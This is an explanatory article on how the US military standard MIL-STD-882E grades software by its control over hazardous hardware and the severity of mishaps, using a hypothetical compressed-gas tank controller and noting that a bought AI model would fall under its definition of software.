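# Software control categories and level of rigor: how military system safety grades software that commands hazardous functions, and where AI models would fall

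## Why does military safety practice grade software by its control over hazards?

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for the ways a system could kill or injure people, destroy equipment or damage the environment, and tries to remove or reduce those dangers. The US Department of Defense has published a common standard for this work, MIL-STD-882, since 1969. Under the current edition, revision E, engineers rate most dangers by how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is. For a software function, they replace likelihood with a grade from 1 to 5, called the software control category, for how much control the function has over the dangerous hardware. This grade and the severity of the worst outcome together determine how much analysis and testing the function must get, which safety engineers call the level of rigor.

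For example, a small computer might control the vent valve on a steel tank of compressed gas. It reads a pressure sensor and opens the valve to let gas out when the pressure gets too high. If the valve stays shut when it should open, the tank can burst next to the people who work on it.

### Hazards, mishaps and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012, revision E) defines the basic terms. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unintentional event that causes death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Environmental harm counts even when it results from a planned event. For the tank, the hazard is gas at a pressure the steel cannot hold, and the mishap is the burst. A jammed valve or a mistake in the controller's code is a causal factor, meaning a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Software can cause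 harm only by setting off a hazard or failing to stop one.

Severity is the size of the harm. The department sorts severity into four categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's tests.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10M or more |
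| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1M to under $10M |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Moderate, reversible | $100K to under $1M |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100K |

Engineers grade the worst credible outcome, so a burst tank is Catastrophic even if most bursts would hurt no one. Catastrophic is category 1, the highest, so an accident that kills one technician gets the same grade as one that kills a thousand people, or one that kills nobody and costs $10 million. Engineers also use severity to classify functions. A function is safety-critical if the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical, and safety-related if it would be Marginal or Negligible. The term safety-significant covers both.

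Probability means the likelihood of the mishap, which is a different thing from the likelihood that some part fails. Its six levels run from A (Frequent) to F (Eliminated), and the definitions are verbal. A Remote mishap, for instance, is unlikely but possible in the life of an item. An appendix offers example figures:

- Frequent: one chance in ten or more
- Probable: from one in 100 up to one in ten
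- Occasional: from one in 1,000 up to one in 100
- Remote: from one in a million up to one in 1,000
- Improbable: less than one in a million

A hazard probability needs a denominator, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item. The Department of the Air Force (2026) says in its safety rules for the Arnold test centre in Tennessee that the probability is meaningless without a period of exposure. Probability level F is only for hazards that no longer exist, so training, warnings and protective equipment cannot bring a hazard down to it.

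Severity and probability together give a risk level.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

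Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank will meet one dangerous pressure surge in its life, and that its only protection is a mechanical relief valve that jams in one surge out of 5,000. The chance of a burst over the tank's life is then 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is Remote, and with a Catastrophic outcome the risk is Serious. If the designers add a second valve that jams equally often but has a different design, so that the two do not jam for the same reason, the chance falls to one in 25 million, or 4 × 10⁻⁸. That is Improbable, and the risk drops to Medium, the lowest level possible for a Catastrophic outcome unless the designers remove the hazard altogether.

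Somebody must then formally accept the risk that remains. *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction on engineering in weapons buying, lets a programme manager accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the programme executive officer, and High risks require acceptance by the acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department. A representative of the system's future users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

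### Why likelihood drops out for software

The relief valve calculation works because there is data on how often valves fail. A manufacturer can cycle five hundred of them until some jam, maintenance crews can count the jams in service, and valves of the same design wear in much the same way wherever they are fitted.

The controller's code does not wear out. If a programmer forgot that a broken pressure sensor sends a reading of zero, the controller will treat a broken sensor as an empty tank and hold the valve shut. Every copy of the code contains that mistake from the first day, and it causes harm whenever a sensor fails at high pressure, and only then. The chance of failure is therefore the chance that the controller receives the triggering input. Nobody has measured that chance, because anyone who had thought of the case would have fixed the code. Records from other controllers don't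 help much, since they ran different code on different tanks.

The Department of Defense argues in paragraph 4.4 of revision E that determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" and cannot be done from historical data. Software is generally specific to its application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. Engineers still disagree about how far this is true, but the department built its method on it. Instead of using probability, the method pairs the potential severity with "the degree of control that software exercises over the hardware".

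Engineers still consider likelihood at a later stage. The department says that the assessment of software risk cannot rely *solely* on severity and probability, and the burst tank is still rated in the ordinary risk matrix. The software's share of that risk is treated differently. Engineers first do the analysis and testing that the software's grade calls for, then use the results as evidence when they judge the hazard as a whole.

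The department does not explain why control should replace probability, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Control is a fact about the design. Before anyone has written code, an engineer can see from a drawing whether the controller opens the valve by itself and whether there is a mechanical relief valve in case the controller fails. Those facts help predict whether a coding mistake would cause a burst, though they reveal little about whether the code contains one. They also show where testing money does the most good, since an error that nothing else can catch deserves a longer search than one a relief valve would cover. A demanding grade therefore requires closer scrutiny of the software but implies nothing about whether the design is bad.

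### What counts as software

The method covers software from any source, including code that a contractor writes for the job, commercial products, government-owned packages, code from older programmes and firmware. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and data that together "enable a computer to perform computational or control functions", and it also counts procedures, rules and documentation.

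A trained AI model bought from a supplier would fit this definition. Most of the model is weights, the numbers set by training, and these are computer data. The rest is a comparatively small amount of ordinary code that uses the weights to compute an output, and this code is computer instructions. If the supplier sells the same model to everybody, it is a commercial off-the-shelf item, which in the department's terms is a commercial item that needs no modification peculiar to the government. A model that the contractor retrains for the programme may lose that label, but newly developed software is covered too. This is an inference, because the department's 2012 wording does not name any kind of AI, but it is hard to see how a bought model wired to the tank's valve could fall outside the definition. Its grade would depend on its control over the valve and on what a burst could do, and would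 be no lower if the supplier refused to let anyone inspect the model.

### From 1969 to Change 1

According to GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry with the document's history, MIL-STD-882 was first issued in July 1969. Revisions followed in 1977, 1984, 1993, 2000 and 2012. The 1984 revision, revision B, was the first to cover software in detail. The armed services published a joint handbook on software safety in 1999 and a new version, the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, in 2010.

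The standard itself became much thinner between the two handbooks. Revision D, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), was a product of acquisition reform, a drive to give contractors fewer detailed instructions. It removed the task descriptions of earlier revisions, and only one of its sections applied by default. Government offices and industry asked for the task descriptions back, and revision E restored them in May 2012. Revision E also added new ones, including functional hazard analysis, a table that lists what a system does, how each function can fail and how bad the result would be. It added software safety techniques and put the software control categories in the part of the standard that applies by default.

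The only formal change to the text of revision E since then is Change 1 of September 2023. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a briefing from a contractor who worked on the effort, the change brought civilian harm from military operations into safety reviews to prompt designers to consider features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. The department also rewrote one paragraph in contractually binding language. Hales's list of changes does not include the software paragraphs.

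No revision F had appeared by December 2026. In 2021 the department set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. Federal agencies must use outside standards where that is lawful and practical. The group identified 31 possible replacements and found one worth a full evaluation, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010, which it rejected in December 2022. Hales reported that the SAE document had no mandatory risk matrix and that its language was not contractually binding.

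The group then turned to the faults of revision E. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), counted 62 gaps in their briefing *MIL-STD-882E*. They said the Air Force would produce revision F, and later revision G, if the group recommended it and the Defense Department's standardization council approved. They also listed the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office among the bodies involved, so AI may well come up. The Arnold rules, which the Department of the Air Force issued on 1 May 2026, still use revision E with Change 1.

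### Which documents bind

MIL-STD-882E binds a contractor when a contract cites it. If the contract names no particular task, only the definitions in section 3 and the general requirements in section 4 are mandatory. The severity categories, the risk matrix and the software control categories are all in section 4, so they apply whenever a contract cites the standard. A programme may use its own versions only with formal approval. At Arnold, for example, the control categories run from A to E, and a software risk that would be Serious under the standard is rated High.

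The numbered tasks are optional, and the government must name each one it wants in the contract. Functional hazard analysis is one of these optional tasks, even though the Department of Defense describes it in an appendix on software as the step where the grading begins. That appendix and the one with the example probability figures are only guidance.

The joint handbook is also guidance, but it has some force. In DoDI 5000.88, the department tells a programme's lead systems engineer to use the method of MIL-STD-882E and the handbook's guidance on software. A government programme office therefore cannot simply ignore the handbook, but whether a contractor must follow it still depends on the contract. The instruction dates from November 2020, and the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no replacement in its entries from November 2024 to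 April 2026.

An implementation guide sits below the handbook and turns the requirements of revision E into lists of software tasks. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, a group of software safety specialists from the armed services, wrote it. The guide is binding only if a contract requires it, but a programme may well meet the people who wrote it, because the group also runs a technical review panel. The panel is still active. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War?* (Mutuel, 2026), a session at an August 2026 safety conference by an Army speaker with co-presenters from the Navy and the Air Force, was about what developers should expect from the panel.

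## What are the five software control categories, and how is one assigned?

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E bases a function's software control category on its autonomy, its authority over hardware and its "redundant fault tolerance", meaning the backup that keeps the system safe when something fails. The categories run from 1, for the most control, to 5, for none.

The category definitions in MIL-STD-882E had already appeared in the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), which describes them as a blend of earlier definitions and lessons from past programmes, suited to unmanned vehicles and groups of linked systems. *Software System Safety Process in 882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference briefing given five months after revision E came out, confirms that the standard uses the handbook's definitions.

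### The five categories on one tank

The gas tank's controller could fall into any of the five categories, depending on what its software does and what else protects the tank. The six designs below, A to F, and their timings are hypothetical. A burst would be Catastrophic in every design.

Category 1, Autonomous, covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when nothing else could detect a failure and prevent the mishap. In design A, the controller opens the vent valve by itself. A fast pump can take the tank from normal pressure to bursting in two seconds, and there is no relief valve. If the code wrongly holds the vent shut, the tank bursts before anyone can react. The department counts only "predetermined" intervention, which engineers must have planned. A technician who happens to be near the pump and might switch it off does not take the function out of category 1.

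Category 2, Semi-Autonomous, has one definition for software that commands hardware and another for software that informs people. Software that commands hardware belongs here if independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the trouble and intervene. In Design B, a slower pump takes twenty minutes to bring the tank to bursting pressure, and a separate pressure switch with its own sensor cuts the pump's power at a set limit. The controller still opens the vent by itself, but a mistake in its code no longer leads directly to a burst. The department accepts even mechanisms that only "partially mitigate" the mishap.

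Naval missile launchers have safeguards of this kind. One example of a safety requirement in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* (Whitford, 2015) is an independent sub-system that floods a missile's canister if the launcher overheats or the missile ignites while still held in the launcher.

Software that informs people belongs in category 2 if an operator must immediately take a planned action in response to prevent a mishap. In design C, the computer isn't connected to the valve. It sounds an alarm when the pressure gets too high, and the operator then has ten minutes to open the vent by hand, which takes two minutes.

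An alarm gets the same grade as a program that moves the valve because people in design C rely on the alarm to know that the tank is in danger. The operator can check a false alarm and ignore it, but cannot respond if the alarm never sounds. In that respect design C is worse protected than design B, where the pressure switch works whatever the controller does. The department still puts both in category 2, though for a Catastrophic outcome category 1 would lead to the same level of rigor.

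Category 3, Redundant Fault Tolerant, also has two definitions. One covers software that commands hardware, and it sets two conditions. A "control entity", roughly whoever or whatever can step in, must complete the command before anything happens, and the system must have redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. In design D, the software sends a command to open or close the vent, but the valve moves only when an operator presses a button to confirm. The tank also has two relief devices that work in different ways, a spring-loaded valve and a bursting disc, which is a thin metal plate that breaks at a set pressure and lets the gas out.

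The two conditions guard against different mistakes. An operator can refuse a wrong command, but if the software never sends the command to open the vent, the operator has nothing to confirm and only the relief devices can prevent the burst.

The second definition in category 3 covers software that generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, again in a system with several independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. The software that produces the tank's on-screen pressure reading fits this definition if the operator uses the reading to decide whether to keep filling and the two relief devices are in place.

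A more serious case is software that decides whether a track, an object that the ship's sensors are following, is friendly. *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, a briefing by Whitford (2015), lists this among the typical safety-critical decisions in Navy weapon software. The software that makes this decision fires nothing itself, but a crew may fire on an aircraft because the software labeled it hostile. Under the department's definitions, the software would be in category 3 if the crew had several independent ways to catch a wrong label, and in category 2 if they had to act on the label immediately with no other information.

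Category 4, Influential, covers software that gives operators information they use to make decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap. Design E keeps the two relief devices and adds a graph of the tank's pressure over the past month, which the site's staff use to decide when to order more gas. A wrong graph might lead them to order too early, but nobody has to act on it to prevent a burst.

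Category 5, No Safety Impact, is for software that does not control safety-significant hardware and does not provide or carry safety-significant information. The condition on carrying information excludes software that people easily overlook. For example, a network program that only passes the pressure reading from the sensor to the controller is not in category 5, because if it delays the reading, the controller acts on an old number. Design F is in category 5 because it only records the dates when crews serviced the tank, for the accounts office, and the crews plan their work from a separate paper schedule.

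### Five questions for the analyst

The department does not set out its definitions as a procedure, but they reduce to five questions.

1. Does the function command hardware or inform people? If it does neither, and carries no safety-significant information, it is in category 5.
2. If it commands hardware, can anything step in when it goes wrong? If not, it is in category 1.
3. Is there time to step in? A safeguard that acts after the burst leaves the function in category 1.
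4. Is the safeguard independent, so that it does not fail for the same reason as the software? An independent safeguard that acts in time puts the function in category 2. Category 3 also requires redundant safeguards and a control entity that must complete the command.
5. If the function informs people, must an operator act on the information to avoid a mishap? If the mishap will follow unless the operator acts at once, the function is in category 2. If people use the information for critical decisions but several independent mechanisms guard against the mishap, it is in category 3. If no action is necessary, it is in category 4.

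| Design | What the software does | What else can prevent a burst | Time available | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opens the vent by itself | Nothing | 2 seconds | 1 |
| B | Opens the vent by itself | Separate pressure switch | 20 minutes | 2 |
| C | Sounds an alarm | Operator, if the alarm sounds | 10 minutes | 2 |
| D | Sends a command that an operator must confirm | Two relief devices | Enough for the devices to open | 3 |
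| E | Shows a monthly graph | Two relief devices | Enough for the devices to open | 4 |
| F | Records service dates | Does not matter for this function | Does not matter | 5 |

Real designs do not always fit neatly into one category. Suppose the controller opens the vent by itself and the tank has the two relief devices, but there is no button to confirm. The tank is as well protected against a missing command as in design D, but no control entity completes the command, so on a strict reading the function is in category 2 rather than category 3. Whitford seems to take a looser view, in which an analyst who claims category 3 must document the redundancies and show how they control each dangerous type of failure. The briefing does not mention the control entity's part at that step. Its example of useful redundancy is the flight software of the Boeing 777, which runs in three channels, each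 with three computing lanes programmed in different languages, and does not depend on a person to complete a command. For a Catastrophic outcome, the strict reading requires more analysis, so it is the safer one to start from.

The opposite design, with a button to confirm commands but no relief devices, cannot be in category 3 either. The operator can refuse a wrong command, but needs another way to see the pressure to notice when the software fails to issue a necessary one. With an independent gauge, a planned response and enough time to act, the function could be in category 2. Otherwise it belongs in category 1.

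A slow alarm also fits none of the definitions exactly. Suppose the pressure takes two days to reach the danger point and only the operator can relieve it. Category 4 does not apply because the operator must act, and category 3 does not apply because there are no redundant mechanisms. Category 2 requires immediate action, which is not needed here, but it is the closest fit because a missed alarm would still let the tank burst.

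### From a list of functions to a list of grades

Analysts normally assign the categories during a functional hazard analysis. In the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), they begin by listing everything they think the system can or should do. They compare this list with the functional specification, then search the hardware's literature for functions missing from both. Bought components are the most likely to have such functions. For example, an off-the-shelf valve controller might close and reopen the vent to test itself whenever its power comes back on. This could be hazardous while the pump is running, so the self-test needs a category too.

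Analysts also have to decide how much counts as one function. Whitford defines a software function as something that takes one or more related inputs and produces an external action, information that an operator or other software can use, or a change in the software's own state. A good function name has a verb and a noun, such as "arm the missile booster". "Perform a Standard Missile engagement" is too large for one analysis, and "close the K1 relay" is too small. For the tank, "run the gas plant" would be too large, "switch on output 4" too small, and "vent the tank" about right.

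The next step is to work out how each function can fail. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list four ways: the function may not happen, work wrongly, happen out of sequence, or happen too early or too late. Whitford uses a Navy handbook's list of nine, which includes operating when not intended, being unable to stop, and receiving or sending wrong data.

Whitford points out that both the severity and the control category can vary from one type of failure to another, so it helps to consider each one separately. In design B, if the vent fails to open, the pressure switch will cut the pump, so that failure is in category 2. If the vent opens by mistake while a technician is working beside its outlet, the switch won't help, because the pressure is falling. Nothing can stop the jet of gas before it hits the technician, so that failure is in category 1, though its severity might be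 only Marginal.

The implementation guide assigns each function the worst severity among its failures. If the same rule were applied separately to the control category, a function could get its severity from one failure and its category from another, describing an accident that cannot happen. A better method is to grade each type of failure on its own and assign the function the most demanding result.

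Analysts rate severity before they choose the control category, and they ignore safeguards when rating it. The burst in design D is still Catastrophic, even though two relief devices make it unlikely. The analysts consider those devices only when choosing the control category. If the devices also lowered the severity, they would reduce the required rigor twice.

In practice, whoever wants a lower grade must justify it. According to Whitford, a programme claiming category 2 must document how it would detect each failure and which independent mechanism would then control the hazard. A programme claiming category 3 must account for every redundancy. So a function with no documented safeguard should stay in category 1, even if the design probably includes one.

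These claims matter a great deal on weapons programmes. Whitford reports that software failures in that practice's weapon and combat systems most often have a Catastrophic worst case. If nearly every function has the same severity, the control category almost alone determines which functions need the most scrutiny.

Engineers can also use the grade to change the design. The Department of Defense handbook describes the method as most valuable while they are still deciding which part of the system performs each function. They can then reduce the software's autonomy, or keep the safety-critical functions few, simple and separate from the rest of the code. They can also ask whether the job needs software at all. Developers often choose software to save weight, power or maintenance when a device without software would do the same job. Such a device also needs a safety assessment, but the department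 notes that it is likely to cost less. For the tank, a spring-loaded relief valve is an obvious candidate.

### Faults in the wording

The definitions are hard to apply literally in several places. The most basic problem is that the Department of Defense never defines "control entity", although Revision E defines 49 other terms and uses this one in four of the five categories. Its use is also inconsistent. In category 1, the control entity is what would intervene if intervention were possible. In the first definition of category 2, "independent safety mechanisms" intervene, while the control entity receives a warning that action is necessary. The second definition has the garbled phrase "operator entity".

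The term "control entity" seems to include machines as well as people, since the department uses "operator" elsewhere in the same table when it means a person. Whitford gives an example in which a launcher may process launch commands only after a separate weapon control system has put it into tactical mode. If machines count, the weapon control system is arguably a control entity and could help the launch function qualify for category 3, which it could not do if only people counted. But two computers may share a mistake that a person would have noticed, so the machine's independence has to be shown separately.

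The definition of category 4 has a different fault. It covers information "of a safety-related nature", but the department reserves "safety-related" for mishaps that are Marginal or Negligible. Taken literally, the definition excludes information about Catastrophic and Critical hazards. Under that reading, two entries in the department's own matrix of control category and severity would never apply, because they are for category 4 software with Catastrophic and Critical outcomes.

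Whitford nevertheless follows the literal reading, in a note directly beneath the matrix that contains the two entries. On that reading, the graph in design E cannot be in category 4, because it concerns a tank that would kill people if it burst. It would probably fall in category 3, since the tank has two relief devices, and would then require more analysis even though nobody needs to look at the graph. Judging by the matrix, the department seems to have used "safety-related" loosely here, to mean anything to do with safety. On that looser reading, the graph stays in category 4, which also seems the sensible result. A programme that relies on the looser reading should say so in its plans, because a reviewer may share Whitford's view.

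The timing note in category 2 appears to be backwards. It concerns displays that require immediate action, and it assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. In design C, the operator has ten minutes and needs two, so the design does not qualify under the note as written. It would qualify if the operator needed twelve minutes, even though the tank would then burst before the operator reached the valve.

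The department almost certainly meant the reverse, that the time required does not exceed the time available. There is a slim chance it meant an operator with exactly enough time, which would suit a definition about immediate action. Even then, the operator must be able to finish before the mishap, and an analyst should check this with real times. An alarm that comes too late has no proper category, because category 1 covers only software that controls hardware. The cautious choice is to treat it like category 1, since nobody can step in, and to add a safeguard that does not depend on the operator.

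Complexity is a less obvious difficulty. The notes to category 1 mention complex functions with several subsystems and interacting parallel processors, while those to category 2 mention moderate complexity, "no parallel processing, or few interfaces". The department's definition of a control category includes no test of complexity, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list it among the things on which an analyst should base the category. A strict reader could therefore move design B up to category 1 merely because its controller runs on a chip with two processors, even though the pressure switch works just as well either way. Complexity is better treated as a reason to doubt whether the planned detection and intervention would work, and so to demand stronger evidence for category 2.

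None of this wording was new in 2012. Smith describes the definitions as the same as the handbook's, so the handbook does not offer a corrected version. Change 1 of 2023 probably left the faults in place too, because Hales's list of its changes does not include the software paragraphs. The working group's list of gaps may include some of these faults, but DeLuca and Vega gave only the total number of gaps.

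Programmes can revise the definitions for their own use with formal approval and, the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities add, a thorough justification. In the handbook, the Department of Defense advises putting every safety term in the contract's statement of work to reduce later conflict. One sentence stating whether a computer can be a control entity would settle the matter before anyone had a stake in the answer.

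### When a category has to change

The Department of Defense assigns a control category to a function in a particular system, and its formal definition grades the function "in context with its system behavior". Identical copies of the tank controller's code could therefore be in different categories if one tank had a separate pressure switch and the other did not. A supplier cannot truthfully sell "category 3 software", because the category depends as much on the buyer's hardware and staff as on the code.

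For the same reason, a grade can become wrong even if the code doesn't change. Under paragraph 4.4.1a, for example, analysts should re-evaluate all the control categories when a programme includes older software functions in a system of systems, which is a set of connected systems that together provide some capability. They should examine the physical and functional connections between the older functions and the rest, and ask whether those functions could now contribute to a mishap of the larger system.

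Design F shows that a program's category can change even when its code does not. Its record of service dates is in category 5 because only the accounts office uses it. Suppose the site connects its tanks to a central filling system, which reads the record and allows a higher pressure in any tank serviced within the past year. A wrong date can now lead the system to overfill a tank with a weakened wall. The record is now safety-significant information, so category 5 no longer fits. If the central system fills tanks without anyone's approval and has no independent limit on pressure, its filling function is in category 1.

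In the handbook, the Department of Defense advises against reserving the term "safety-critical" for software whose failure alone would cause the mishap (a single point of failure), as some programmes do. It says that joint review boards often reject such definitions. Such a definition can miss a function that has a backup within its own system but is a single point of failure in the larger one. For instance, two tanks might each have a pressure switch as a backup, but if the site later routes both switches through one network box, a fault in that box disables both backups.

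The same reasoning applies outside systems of systems. Design C is in category 2 only while an operator is there to hear the alarm. If the site cuts its night shift, nobody will be there at night to hear it and intervene, even though the equipment has not changed. Paragraph 4.4.1a does not cover this case, but under another part of MIL-STD-882E the programme office must consider changes to a system's users, interfaces, hardware and software throughout its life. A change in staffing could therefore lead the office to reconsider the software's category.

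Paragraph 4.4.1 uses "shall" to require programmes to apply the category definitions, but the reassessment rule uses "should", which normally signals a recommendation. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities want the functional hazard analysis kept current through every phase of development, and they advise the government to state in the contract how often the developer must update it. If the contract is silent, a developer could deliver grades that were correct for an early drawing of the tank, and nobody would have a clear contractual right to new ones.

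## How do control category and severity set the required rigor?

Analysts grade a software function's control over a hazard and the severity of the hazard's worst outcome, then look up the two grades in a matrix. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigor. Index 1 requires the most analysis and testing, and index 5 requires none.

### The worksheet behind the matrix

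Severity and control category both come from the functional hazard analysis. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities give an example worksheet with nine columns. The first five list a part of the system, what it does, how each function can fail, the consequences of the failure and their severity. The other four record whether the function is safety-significant, its control category and index, the software modules that carry it out, and any new requirements that would reduce the danger.

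In design B, the controller opens the vent by itself, and a separate pressure switch can stop the pump. A shortened worksheet for that vent might look like this, with one example of each of the four kinds of failure analysts consider.

| Kind of failure | Example | Worst result | Severity | Control category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The vent stays shut as the pressure rises | Burst | Catastrophic | 2 |
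| Malfunctioning | The vent opens at normal pressure while a technician is beside the outlet | Jet of gas hits the technician | Marginal | 1 |
| Out of sequence | The vent opens before the technician has put the guard over the outlet | Jet of gas hits the technician | Marginal | 1 |
| Mistimed | The vent opens after the pressure has passed what the steel can hold | Burst | Catastrophic | 2 |

The pressure switch would probably prevent both bursts, but it affects only the last column. The function's severity is still Catastrophic, the worst category in the table.

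Analysts also keep a list of things the system should not do, such as opening the vent during maintenance. For each one, they must ensure that either the system has no means of doing it or an interlock prevents it when it would be dangerous.

Every requirement that helps carry out a safety-significant function then takes on that function's index. Programmers write the level at the top of each safety-significant module, and safety engineers mark it on the test cases. A programmer who opens the vent module years later can see how much checking a change will need.

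### Reading the matrix

The Department of Defense sets the index for every combination of control category and severity.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-Autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant Fault Tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No Safety Impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

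In the worksheet for design B, the two failures that end in a burst have index 1 and the two that end in a jet of gas have index 3. The vent function therefore has index 1.

The same lookup works for all six tank designs. The last column of the next table assumes a smaller tank, whose burst could leave one person with a permanent partial disability but could not kill anyone.

| Design | Control category | Index if a burst is Catastrophic | Index if a burst is Critical |
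|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens the vent, no backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: opens the vent, separate pressure switch | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C: sounds an alarm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D: operator confirms, two relief devices | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| E: monthly graph, two relief devices | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| F: service dates for the accounts office | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Moving from category 1 to category 2 changes the index only when the outcome is Critical. If a burst could kill, adding a pressure switch to design A makes the tank much safer but does not reduce the required analysis. To reach index 2, the engineer would have to get the function into category 3, with redundant safeguards and an operator who completes each command. It seems prudent not to reduce the analysis for a single backup when lives are at stake, since the backup may itself fail.

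Severity also limits the index, so a function with a Marginal outcome never gets one stricter than 3, however much control it has. Software that could put two people in hospital, with no lasting harm and less than $1 million in losses, does not require analysis of its design or code, even if nothing could stop it once it went wrong.

The faults in the wording of the control categories also affect the required rigor. On Whitford's strict reading of category 4, the graph in design E moves to category 3 and its index changes from 3 to 2, so someone must analyse the design of a program that draws a monthly chart. If the controller opens the vent by itself and the tank has two relief devices, the dispute is between categories 2 and 3. The strict reading gives index 1, which requires an analysis of the code, and the looser one gives index 2, which does not.

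### Why index 1 is not a bad mark

The matrix looks much like the ordinary risk matrix, with severity across the top and low numbers for the most serious cases, but the Department of Defense warns that it "is not an assessment of risk". For example, designs A and B both have index 1 for a burst that could kill, although B has a backup and A has none.

Engineers can show the difference between the two designs with a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine to cause an accident, which they can use to calculate the accident's probability. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities advise setting the software's probability of failure to 1, as if the code were certain to fail. In design A, a dangerous surge of pressure would then always burst the tank. In design B, if the pressure switch fails in one surge out of 1,000 (an invented figure), the chance of a burst would be one in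 1,000. Both controllers need the same amount of analysis, even though the tank's safety depends far less on the results in design B.

Passing every analysis and test doesn't change the index either. The controller still has index 1, because it still opens the vent and the tank could still kill someone. The analysis and testing make a mistake in the code less likely, but they don't give design A a backup, so the tank still bursts if a mistake remains.

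### What each index demands

The Department of Defense uses one sentence per index to describe the required work. At index 5, the programme does not have to do any safety analysis or testing once a safety engineer has judged that the function does not affect safety.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Extra tasks in the joint services' guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | 53 |
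| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | 48 |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | 37 |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | 26 |
| 5 | None | None | None |

Engineers cannot plan a project from phrases this short. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using the car industry's safety standard in military work, makes the related criticism that the military standard does little to define specific measures for each level of risk.

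The guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities fills the gap with a long table of tasks. Some apply at every index, such as the hazard analyses and a review of the code against rules like those of MISRA, a motor industry body that publishes coding standards. The last column above gives the number of tasks that depend on the index, from the requirements phase to the end of testing. Even index 4 has 26 of these, including tracing each safety requirement to a hazard and to the software's architecture, so a programme that follows the guide does much more than the "safety-specific testing" in the standard.

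Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds only five tasks, all of which involve close study of the code. Engineers follow every path through a safety function to check that it ends where it should, and look for unused code. They confirm that every variable and statement in the safety-critical modules has a defined purpose. They walk through the code in detail, inspect it again for ways it could contribute to a fault, and test it to modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

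The authorities also say who leads each task. These are typical:

| Phase | Task | Who leads it | Indexes that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Trace each safety requirement to a hazard | System safety engineers | 1 to 4 |
| Requirements | Write requirements for tolerating faults | Software requirements team | 1 to 3 |
| Design | Separate demanding functions from less demanding ones | Software design architect | 1 and 2 |
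| Coding | Test each unit of code | Programmers | 1 to 4 |
| Coding | Walk through safety-critical code in detail | Architect and programmers | 1 |
| Testing | Feed the software abnormal values | Test team | 1 and 2 |

Software safety engineers support most of this work but lead only part of it. The developer's programmers and testers do much of the rest, so the authorities want them to help decide the tasks at the start. On projects that release software in short cycles, the developer repeats the same phases for each small batch of functions.

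No index requires an independent review by itself. The table includes reviews of the requirements, design and code by people outside the development team, but the developer has to arrange them only if the contract says so. The developer could therefore complete all 53 tasks for a function with index 1 without any outsider reading its code.

Keeping functions separate reduces later testing. Suppose the program that records service dates, which has index 5, shares a computer with the vent controller, and nothing in the design isolates them from each other. When programmers update the vent controller, testers must also test the service-date program at the vent controller's level of rigor, because a fault in one program could disrupt the other.

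### What the analysts look for

Whitford recommends organising all this work around the points where the software makes a dangerous decision. For the tank, the decision is whether the pressure is high enough to open the vent. Because software decides from data, analysts look for data that is late, lost, corrupted, invalid or inconsistent with other data, and then for anything that would catch the problem.

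When analysts review the requirements, they check whether the specification covers every input the controller could receive, as well as the case where an expected input never arrives. The problem of a broken pressure sensor that sends a reading of zero is easiest to catch at this stage. If the specification does not define what the controller should do with an impossible reading, the programmer has to guess.

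The architecture analysis covers how the parts communicate. Suppose the controller sends its command to a second small computer on the valve. Whitford would want that computer to reply that it will comply, that it cannot comply or that it has complied. If the reply confirms only that the command arrived, the controller cannot detect that the vent is still shut.

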